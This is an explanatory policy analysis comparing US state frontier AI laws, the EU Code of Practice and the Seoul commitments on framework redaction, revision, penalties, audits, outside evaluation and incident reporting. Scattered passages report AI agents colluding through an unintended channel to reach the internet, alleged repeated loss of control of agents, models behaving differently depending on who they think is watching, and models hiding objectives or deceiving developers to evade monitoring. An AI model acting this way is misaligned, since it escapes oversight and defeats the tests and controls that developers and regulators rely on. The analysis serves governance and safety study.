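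The European Commission's Code of Practice requires a company to publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Code doesn't specify who decides this, so the company makes the first judgement. It can skip the summary of a Model Report if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference model. If all its models meet those criteria, it can skip the summary of the framework too. Summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. The company doesn't have to mark or explain these omissions, and the Code sets no deadline for publication.

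### Confidential reports on internal use

Large developers must send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California, a developer can choose the other schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services in writing, but in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to it.

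The public does not see these summaries. California limits access to staff with a specific need to know and exempts the summaries from its public records law, according to the copy of the statute on Counsel Stack. Illinois does the same. New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the records could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't apply, but a court would probably reject this because the act provides for developers to submit the summaries confidentially.

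*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that internal use matters because developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had turned off safeguards to test its agents' hacking skills. The agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model, found an unintended way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. The state laws required no transparency report on that model because OpenAI had not deployed it.

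A quarterly summary might not have given the states any warning, because it covers only the company's own assessments, and the company may have missed the danger.

The states also differ in how far they can share the summaries. Under the New York State Senate's text, the DIGIT office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sharing them with the attorney general. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

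### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose an imaginary company's framework contains this paragraph, with invented figures. The AI Office receives it in full:

> We train the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A smaller model checks each answer and blocks any with a danger score above 0.7. We built this filter from 40,000 conversations written by former weapons inspectors. In tests before release, it must block at least 96 per cent of dangerous answers. It works less well when users mix languages, so staff read a sample of those conversations every day. The chief executive may release a model that misses the 96 per cent target if other safeguards make up for it.

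The published version for the three states could look like this:

> We train the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A smaller model checks each answer and blocks any with a danger score above *(removed: score)*. We trained this filter on *(removed: training data)*. In tests before release, it must block at least 96 per cent of dangerous answers. It works less well when *(removed: known weakness)*, so staff read a sample of those conversations every day. The chief executive may release a model that misses the 96 per cent target if other safeguards make up for it.

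A public summary for the EU could be much shorter:

> We train the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A filter checks its answers, and we test the filter before release.

The company needs a legal ground for each removal:

| Text | State ground for removing it | Explanation to publish | EU ground for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.7 | Public safety | Attackers could write requests that stay just below the score. | Protects the safeguard |
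| Training data | Trade secrets | Competitors could copy the filter. | Sensitive commercial information |
| Weakness with mixed languages | Public safety | Attackers could use the weakness to get past the filter. | Protects the safeguard |
| The 96 per cent target and the chief executive's power | None | None, because the text stays in | A summary can omit detail |

The company has the strongest case for redacting the weakness, because anyone could exploit it immediately. It has a weaker case for redacting the score, since users can't see how the filter scores their conversations. The trade secret claim would fail if the company had already described the training data in a research paper.

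The company might also want to hide the 96 per cent target, but it would struggle to show that removing it was "necessary". An attacker could work out from the target that getting the model to produce 17 dangerous answers gives about an even chance that the filter misses at least one, if the filter just meets the target and each attempt is independent (1 − 0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). But the target does not tell the attacker how to beat the filter, and outsiders need it to judge whether the filter is enough.

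The EU summary would not be detailed enough to meet the state laws, which require the framework to describe how the company applies its safeguards and reviews them before release. The summary leaves out the target and the chief executive's power.

### Combining the two sets of rules

A single document creates a problem when it includes a passage that only the EU Code requires. For example, the Code requires a company to forecast when its models will reach the next risk tier. The company might consider the date commercially sensitive and leave it out of its EU summary. But if the forecast is also in the framework it publishes in California, the company must publish the date or show that it is a trade secret.

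The company can't cite EU law to justify a redaction in the United States, because the states' list mentions only federal and state law. This should rarely matter, because the EU's confidentiality rule restricts what the AI Office does with the text, and the company can still publish its own document.

The simplest solution is to put the forecast and similar passages in an EU annex outside the state framework. The annex shouldn't contain anything the states' ten topics require, or an attorney general could argue the published framework is incomplete.

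The published state framework can usually replace the EU summary if the company adds a short account of risks that only the EU covers, such as manipulation. The framework should also satisfy the Seoul commitments, under which companies should be open about how they carry out their promises unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share what they can't publish with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

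### False and misleading statements

All three state laws forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The laws also forbid large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

This makes it risky to write the public and confidential versions separately. In the example above, a communications team might try to improve the EU summary by adding "We never release a model until its filter passes our tests." That sentence would be false, because the full text lets the chief executive release a model before its filter passes. The company could hardly call the statement reasonable when its own framework contradicts it. The state bans could still apply to the EU summary, because they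 are not limited to documents that the state laws require.

Leaving out details is not misleading in itself, especially if the company marks the gap. Cutting a qualification but keeping the promise it qualified is more dangerous. The company should therefore write the full text first, cut it to produce the public versions, and have someone who knows the full text check what remains.

A state might never see the contradiction, because the AI Office has to keep the full text confidential. But an employee could report it under the whistleblower protections in California's and Illinois's laws, or an Illinois auditor could find it. The bans aren't limited to public statements, so they should also apply to the confidential summaries of internal use.

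### How much to publish

The main argument for confidentiality is that some details would help attackers. A company's plans for the next six months would also be valuable to its competitors. Companies may be more candid with a regulator because an admission that a safeguard is weak won't immediately become public.

The California Legislature found that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that voluntary reporting by developers had not been consistent or sufficient. Public texts also let outsiders catch changes that a regulator might miss. Because both versions of Anthropic's scaling policy were public, Williams and Freund could show that the company had dropped nuclear and radiological risks from it. Such outside checks could help the AI Office, whose model evaluation unit is small.

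We have little evidence yet of how much developers redact. OpenAI's public framework has no manipulation tiers or forecast, but California requires neither, so their absence doesn't suggest that OpenAI redacted them there. Developers can withhold information more easily by writing a framework so vague that it has nothing to redact, and counting redactions would miss this. Stelling and colleagues found vague wording in most of the frameworks they scored, so it may be a bigger problem than redaction.

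The state laws' biggest weakness here is that a redaction hides the text from state regulators as well as the public. New York could fix this without new legislation, because the New York State Senate's text allows the DIGIT office to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. Such a rule would need to specify the unredacted version, since the office can already read the published one. It would also need to address confidentiality, because the act's own exemption from public records law covers incident and internal-use reports but not frameworks. Until the legislature extended that exemption, developers would have to rely on the state's general protection for trade secrets and similar information.

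## Revising the document and being penalised for breaking it

A safety framework goes out of date quickly because models and tests keep changing. The state laws and the EU Code let a developer revise its framework at any time without asking for approval, but the developer must follow the current version until it does.

### The revision rules

California's law requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a "material modification", the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. None of the laws defines "material", but raising a threshold must count. Strengthening a safeguard probably counts too, because the laws don't distinguish between changes that strengthen a framework and changes that weaken it.

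The EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists three steps in adopting a framework: creating it, implementing it and updating it. The Code's rules for reviewing the framework are more detailed.

| | State laws | EU Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after a model goes on the EU market | No fixed interval |
| Earlier review | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | When the company has good reason to think the framework is inadequate or that it isn't following it, for instance after a serious incident | Not specified |
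| Content of the review | Not specified | Whether the framework is adequate, each departure from it and the reason, and a plan to prevent further departures | Not specified |
| After a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Record the reasons, date and version number in a changelog; send the full text to the AI Office within five business days | Explain the change publicly, with no deadline |

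OpenAI uses one procedure for both sets of rules. In its governance framework, it commits to an assessment at least every 12 months and a public changelog within 30 days of a material update. Its lawyers oversee updates, and material ones go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company.

### Raising a threshold

Suppose the imaginary company with the biological weapons clause wants to raise its Tier 1 threshold from 60 to 70 per cent of its laboratory problems. Its biologists have found that novices still fail in a real laboratory even with help from a model that scores 60 per cent. The safety margin stays at eight points, so the company would treat a model as reaching the tier at 62 per cent instead of 52. It makes the change in 2028, when the Illinois framework duty is also in force.

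| Date | Step | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | The company consults outside specialists and, where appropriate, its home government. | Seoul commitments |
| Monday 6 March | The company approves the new text and completes the changelog. | EU Code |
| Monday 13 March | Last day to give the AI Office the full text | EU Code |
| Wednesday 5 April | Last day to publish the new text and the justification | State laws |
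| By March 2029 | Next yearly review, or earlier if the EU's 12 months run out first | State laws and EU Code |

The state laws don't specify when a change takes effect. Suppose that on 20 March the company releases a model without the Tier 1 safeguards because it scored 57 per cent. That score is below the new threshold, but the company's website still shows the old one. An attorney general could argue that the company has to comply with its published framework. The company could reply that having 30 days to publish a change means the change can be made before it is published. The company can avoid the dispute by publishing the new text before relying on it.

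The state laws set no standard for justifying a change, so a developer might only have to say "our tests have improved", whereas the AI Office could object that the new threshold is too high. The state requirement to give reasons still has some value, because Anthropic would have to publish a reason if it dropped nuclear and radiological risks from its compliance framework, as it did from its voluntary scaling policy.

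A revision can't undo an earlier breach. If the company discovers in May that it skipped a test in April, removing the test from the framework only helps with later models.

### How a company's own words bind it

All three state laws penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The attorney general does not have to prove that the failure hurt anyone or that any law required the promise. California could therefore enforce the safety margin that the company wrote into its biological threshold for the EU Code.

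The EU Code requires signatories to implement the measures in their frameworks, so the AI Office could also object if the company breaks a promise about internal use that it wrote for New York. To fine the company, the European Commission would still have to show a breach of the AI Act itself, such as a failure to reduce systemic risks under Article 55.

The EU Code's yearly assessment could also help American prosecutors, because the company has to write down each departure from its framework. A state attorney general could try to obtain that record by subpoena.

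### A promise about manipulation

Suppose the company publishes a single global framework and names it as its frontier AI framework for all three states. To satisfy the EU Code, it includes this promise:

> Before releasing a model, we will measure how far it shifts the political views of 1,000 volunteers. We will not release it if the average shift is more than five points on a 100-point scale.

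In May 2028 a competitor releases a new model, and the company rushes out its own after testing it on only 400 volunteers. The average shift was three points, so the model might well have passed the full test. But the company has still broken its promise, and the AI Office can ask why.

Whether a state can penalise the company depends on what "its own frontier AI framework" includes. On a narrow reading, the framework is only the promises about catastrophic risk, because the state laws define a framework as protocols for managing that risk. A test of political persuasion would then not be part of the framework, even though it is in the same document.

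On the broad reading, the framework is the whole document the company published under that name. The company chose to include the manipulation test and did not mark it as separate. California's law also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include public trust. An attorney general could add that a model able to manipulate people might use that ability to escape its developer's control, which is a catastrophic risk if the potential harm is large enough.

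The narrow reading seems stronger, because the penalty depends on a term that the law defines. No court has yet decided the question. The company would also lose this defence if it broke a promise that covers several risks. For example, if the framework required a safety board to review all test results before release, and the board never met, the company would have skipped its review of the biological tests as well.

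Even if a court adopted the narrow reading, the attorney general could argue under general consumer protection law that the broken promise misled customers. That argument does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws.

### The size of the penalties

| Regime | Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
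| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general |
| EU | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the breach also infringes the AI Act | European Commission |
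| Seoul commitments | None | Nobody |

The three states scale the penalty to the severity of the violation. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Private citizens cannot sue under New York's or Illinois's act.

The EU fine comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers intentional and negligent infringements. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The fine also applies to companies that give the Commission false information or refuse it access to a model.

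For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. A first violation in all three states would cost it at most $3 million. A company that expected to earn more than $3 million by releasing a model a week early would have little financial reason to finish its tests. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation are probably stronger deterrents.

The state penalties could be higher if a court counted several violations, but the laws don't specify how to count them. Suppose a company skips the same biological test for three models. If each release is a separate violation, it could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, or $17 million in total. If all three releases count as one violation, the total is at most $3 million. It is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a court has ruled on the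 first.

### Several penalties for one breach

A developer that skips a biological test before a worldwide release could face penalties in all three states and the EU. Each state law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and none of the state laws reduces the penalty for a developer that has already paid one elsewhere. A court might consider earlier penalties when setting the amount, but the laws do not require it to. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that the Commission need not consider fines from outside the EU.

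A single state could also find more than one violation in the same events. If the developer skipped the test and then publicly claimed to have completed it, the false statement would be a separate violation. Failing to report a resulting critical safety incident would be another.

An earlier breach of California's law probably would not raise the maximum penalty in New York to $3 million. New York's penalty section covers violations of New York's own act, so a company's first breach of that act should count as a first violation.

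### Allegations and the first lawsuit

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public allegation of an SB 53 breach in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as having "High" cybersecurity capability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group argues that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

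*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches in September. OpenAI had published its governance framework, which set out risk tiers, in May. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

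The allegation is strongest on loss of control. In its governance framework, OpenAI doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model, and it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed loss of control using its tiers, and it may have broken the framework if it made no such assessment. The allegation is much weaker on manipulation, because the framework has no tiers for that risk.

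Neither allegation is known to have led to a penalty. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow "its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information. These are allegations, and the case is at an early stage.

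The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. Those older laws let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, while SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework. They can also cover promises that OpenAI made in blog posts or internal policies. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, including a breach of another statute.

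The European Commission's only known enforcement steps so far are its requests for information. It is not known to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

### What drafters can do

A company with a global framework can reduce its exposure by adding clauses like these:

> Sections 1 to 10 are our frontier AI framework under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Annex A, on manipulation, applies only to models we offer in the EU and is not part of that framework. Sentences that begin "We commit to" are binding. Passages headed "Research plans" describe intentions that may change. If an annex conflicts with sections 1 to 10, the annex takes precedence only under the law we wrote it for.

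The scope clause would give the company a much better defence in the manipulation example, because it makes clear that the promise is separate. It would help less with a stricter biological test in an EU annex. That test manages a catastrophic risk, so an attorney general could argue that it meets the legal definition of a framework whatever the company calls it.

OpenAI's governance framework limits some promises to the EU, such as writing a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework. But the whole document is also OpenAI's Californian framework, which makes the EU passages harder to separate from the rest.

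Labelling content as non-binding is useful for research goals and forecasts, but it can't make the required content optional, because the state laws require a developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. If a developer labelled its description of safeguards as non-binding, a court could ignore the label or find that the developer had not published a compliant framework.

If the precedence clause says that the strictest rule always applies, it settles every conflict but could turn each EU promise about biological weapons or cyberattacks into one that three American states can enforce. Limiting each annex to its own regime avoids this, as long as staff know which rule applies to which release.

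Drafters can also plan for small failures, such as Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of tests. A framework could let a named executive extend a testing deadline by up to 14 days, provided the executive records the reason and the company doesn't release the model in the meantime. A short delay would then comply with the framework. The exception has to be narrow, because a framework that let the chief executive waive any safeguard would give the public little protection, and the AI Office could reject it as inadequate.

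## Audits and outside evaluators

A rule that lets an executive extend a testing deadline works only if the executive uses it honestly. No American law yet requires anyone outside the company to check this, but Illinois will require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028.

An audit of this kind checks whether a developer followed its framework, while an outside evaluation measures how dangerous a model is. Suppose a company applies its strongest biological safeguards to any model that scores at least 52 per cent on its laboratory problems, and its new model scores 50. An auditor would check that the biology team ran the test when it promised to and recorded the score correctly. An evaluator would test the model and might get 63 per cent with better prompts. The company would then pass its audit while releasing a model that needs stronger safeguards.

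| Regime | Outside audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Every year from 2028 | Disclosure only |
| EU Code | Only "as appropriate" | Required, with two exceptions |
| California and New York | None | Disclosure only |
| Seoul commitments | None | Companies consider it |

Under a disclosure requirement, a developer must report in its framework and transparency reports how it uses outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any.

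### The Illinois audit, step by step

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The framework duty also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of records to examine. The law requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the report. A company that hired its auditor in December 2028 could arguably comply and publish the first results in 2029.

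The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, redactions and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting, disclosure statements and whistleblower protections are in other sections. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole act, which is broader than the enacted text allows.

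The audit partly covers incidents, because the framework must cover the response to them. The auditor should check whether staff followed the framework's incident response procedure, but does not have to check whether the company reported an incident to the state within 72 hours unless the framework commits the company to doing so.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in such specialists.

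The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest" or expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. It also doesn't limit how many years the same firm can serve, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year has some reason to be lenient.

**Access.** The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly guarantee interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests this could be a serious gap. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier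 AI development?*, that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

**Report.** The lead auditor signs a report that contains:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the firm manages such conflicts;
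- the method and the kinds of information reviewed.

A favourable report does not protect the developer from a lawsuit. The auditor looks for substantial compliance, but the attorney general can seek a penalty for any failure to comply with the framework. An unfavourable report would give the attorney general a list of failures to investigate.

Once the auditor delivers the report, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public, and to send that version to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

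DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces the same maximum penalties as one that breaks its framework.

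### Outside evaluation under the EU Code

Signatories of the EU Code must have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. In the European Commission's text, "independent" means that the evaluator does not depend on the company financially or operationally and reaches its own conclusions. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk and in testing models, as well as adequate information security.

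The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The company submits any available reports from the evaluators to the AI Office with the Model Report, but the evaluators control publication.

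The Code allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model with regard to the risk in question. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. The new model must meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
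- It has no known differences that would materially raise the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could easily qualify. A new flagship usually could not, except for a risk where its relevant capabilities had not advanced. The exception's weakness is that a reference model from before July 2025 may never have had an outside evaluation.

The other exception applies if the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company can then go ahead without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, for example by widening its safety margin from eight points to twelve. Whichever exception it uses, the company must also justify it to the AI Office.

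A company planning a release on 1 March 2027 would need to open a public call by 4 January to leave 20 business days for the search and 20 for the tests. That schedule leaves no time for public holidays or negotiating contracts.

After release, signatories must still give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Signatories cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

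None of these evaluators has to check whether the company followed its framework. The company does that itself in its yearly framework assessment.

### Could one engagement serve every regime?

| | Illinois audit | EU outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once a year | Before a model's release, with access afterwards |
| Testing the model | Not required | Required |
| Risks | Catastrophic risks under state law | Also manipulation and any other systemic risk the company has identified |
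| Following the framework | Checked | Not checked |
| Transparency reports and summaries of internal use | Checked | Not checked |
| Internal controls | Assessed | Not assessed |
| Main readers | The public and state officials, with redactions | The company and the AI Office |

An Illinois audit report would therefore give the AI Office no new evidence about what a model can do, and Illinois could not use EU evaluations to check whether the company's public statements were true or whether its safety staff could stop a release.

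One contract could still cover both jobs if it included these steps:

1. Before each major release, evaluators test the model for every systemic risk and report in time for the Model Report.
2. Once a year, auditors compare the framework with the company's records, interview staff and check how the company used the evaluators' findings.
3. The auditors also check the passages that only the EU Code requires, which helps the company with its own yearly assessment.
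4. The auditors write one report on Section 10 for Illinois and a separate one on the EU passages.

The separate reports matter because the company must publish everything in the Illinois report that it has no legal ground to redact. If the auditors included a missed manipulation test there, the company would have to publish a failure that Illinois law may not cover. The auditors will have to decide whether a promise to run such a test is part of the framework, probably before any court does.

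The evaluators and auditors should come from different firms. An auditor has to check whether the evaluations took place as the framework requires, so a firm that did both jobs would be auditing its own work.

Each firm should also meet both independence tests. A small testing organisation that earned most of its income from one developer might be too dependent on that developer to pass the EU Code's test, even if it had no financial interest in the developer for Illinois purposes. An auditor that owned a few of the developer's shares would fail the Illinois test, even if it were independent enough for the Code.

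New York and California would only require the framework and transparency reports to describe these arrangements accurately. But auditors who also checked compliance with SB 53 would probably need to register in California from 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from conducting a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

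### The missing audit standard

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, that phrase normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning, evidence and independence, but not how many attempts to defeat a safeguard are enough. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

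Even supporters of audits accept much of this. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped with the Illinois bill, names only one generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023. That framework is voluntary and offers guidance on managing risk rather than a method for auditing. The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two bills partly because national and international standards were still developing.

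A compliance audit can use the company's own promises as its standard. An auditor doesn't need a theory of biological risk to check whether a test took place before a release. This works only if the promises are precise. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company "may solicit" outside advice, so it complies whether or not it asks for any. The audit will therefore be toughest on the developers that commit to the most.

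Another reply is that the law will create demand for auditors and developers still have a year to prepare. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty starts. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit institute called AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI plans pilot projects but does not aim to become an auditor itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage admits that the field has "a long way to go".

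*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) outlines a possible standard with four assurance levels, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below it, and recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI. The audits would verify a developer's safety claims and evaluate its systems, including models the developer uses only internally. This is close to the shared scope above and much broader than what Illinois requires.

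Finding enough qualified auditors is a harder problem. Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already test models under voluntary agreements with developers, but checking a company's records and controls is different work. Accounting firms have experience with that work but know little about frontier models. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role.

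Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. The evaluators would then have the contact with staff that Chiodo wants. But Chiodo fears they would befriend the people they are meant to criticise, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

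### What tests cannot prove

Some problems with evaluation would remain even with more evaluators. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that testing a model's behaviour can show that it has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that hid such an objective during the tests would produce the same results as a model without one. Krywko describes research from August 2026 in which models changed their behaviour slightly depending on who they thought was using them, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies.

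Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well. In one experiment they cite, simple classifiers applied to that activity caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. They add that outside evaluators rarely have the access this requires. The EU Code already lists internal activity among the kinds of access a company should give "as appropriate", so the AI Office could push for that access without changing the text. An Illinois auditor can confirm that a company ran its deception tests, but should not certify that the model is honest.

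### Licensing the auditors

Several governments are considering independent verification organisations, which are government-approved private bodies that check AI developers. California's SB 813 sets criteria for designating them and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary, so developers do not have to hire one.

In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license such organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition, which expects a bill in early 2027. DLA Piper reports that the draft federal Great American AI Act would go further than California by requiring large developers to hire licensed organisations for audits. Illinois will accept a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires equivalent audits.

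Licensing could exclude unqualified firms and give the others common rules, but it would not remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own auditors. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's accounts, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's. But a large accounting firm can afford to lose one of its thousands of clients more easily than a frontier AI specialist that might have five. Regulators may therefore need to assign auditors to developers or limit how long each auditor serves a developer.

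## Reporting one incident under several deadlines

When a model causes harm or someone steals it, the developer has to alert regulators within days or hours, whereas an auditor reviews the developer's work months later. The EU and the three states differ on which events must be reported and how soon. The Seoul commitments don't require incident reporting.

### Events and deadlines

| Regime | Reportable event | Clock starts when the developer | Deadline | Report goes to |
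|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
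| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | discovers the danger | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days | AI Office and any relevant national authority |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 5 days | The same |
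| EU Code | Death | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights rules | becomes aware of its model's involvement | 15 days | The same |

Summaries of these laws are not always reliable. CSIS says Illinois has the same 15-day deadline as California, but the Illinois General Assembly's text requires a report within 72 hours. The New York and Illinois reporting duties start on 1 January 2027, so California's is the only state deadline that already applies.

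The EU deadlines bind only companies that have signed the Code. Article 55 of the AI Act requires everyone else to report "without undue delay", so a non-signatory such as Meta has no fixed deadline.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. It can be any of the following:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
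- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

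A single injury is enough to make weight theft or loss of control reportable, but deception is the only event a developer must report before anyone is harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that requiring harm sets a very high bar for a report that takes little effort, since governments would want the information before a disaster.

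The high bar also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. If thieves steal a model and threaten to attack a hospital with it the next day, lives are in imminent danger. But nobody has been hurt yet, so the theft is not a critical safety incident and the rule does not apply.

The EU Code covers many more events than the states do, because it sets no minimum number of victims and the model's involvement can be indirect. If one person dies after following a chatbot's medical advice, and the company thinks it reasonably likely that the advice led to the death, the company must report it within ten days. The states would require a report only if the death also fell under one of their four categories.

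Cybersecurity breaches under the Code include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines this as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it does not have to report a theft that harmed nobody.

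A company that also sells high-risk AI systems may have to file a separate report. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes reports on those systems, under Article 73 of the Act, from reports on general-purpose models under Article 55.

### When each clock starts

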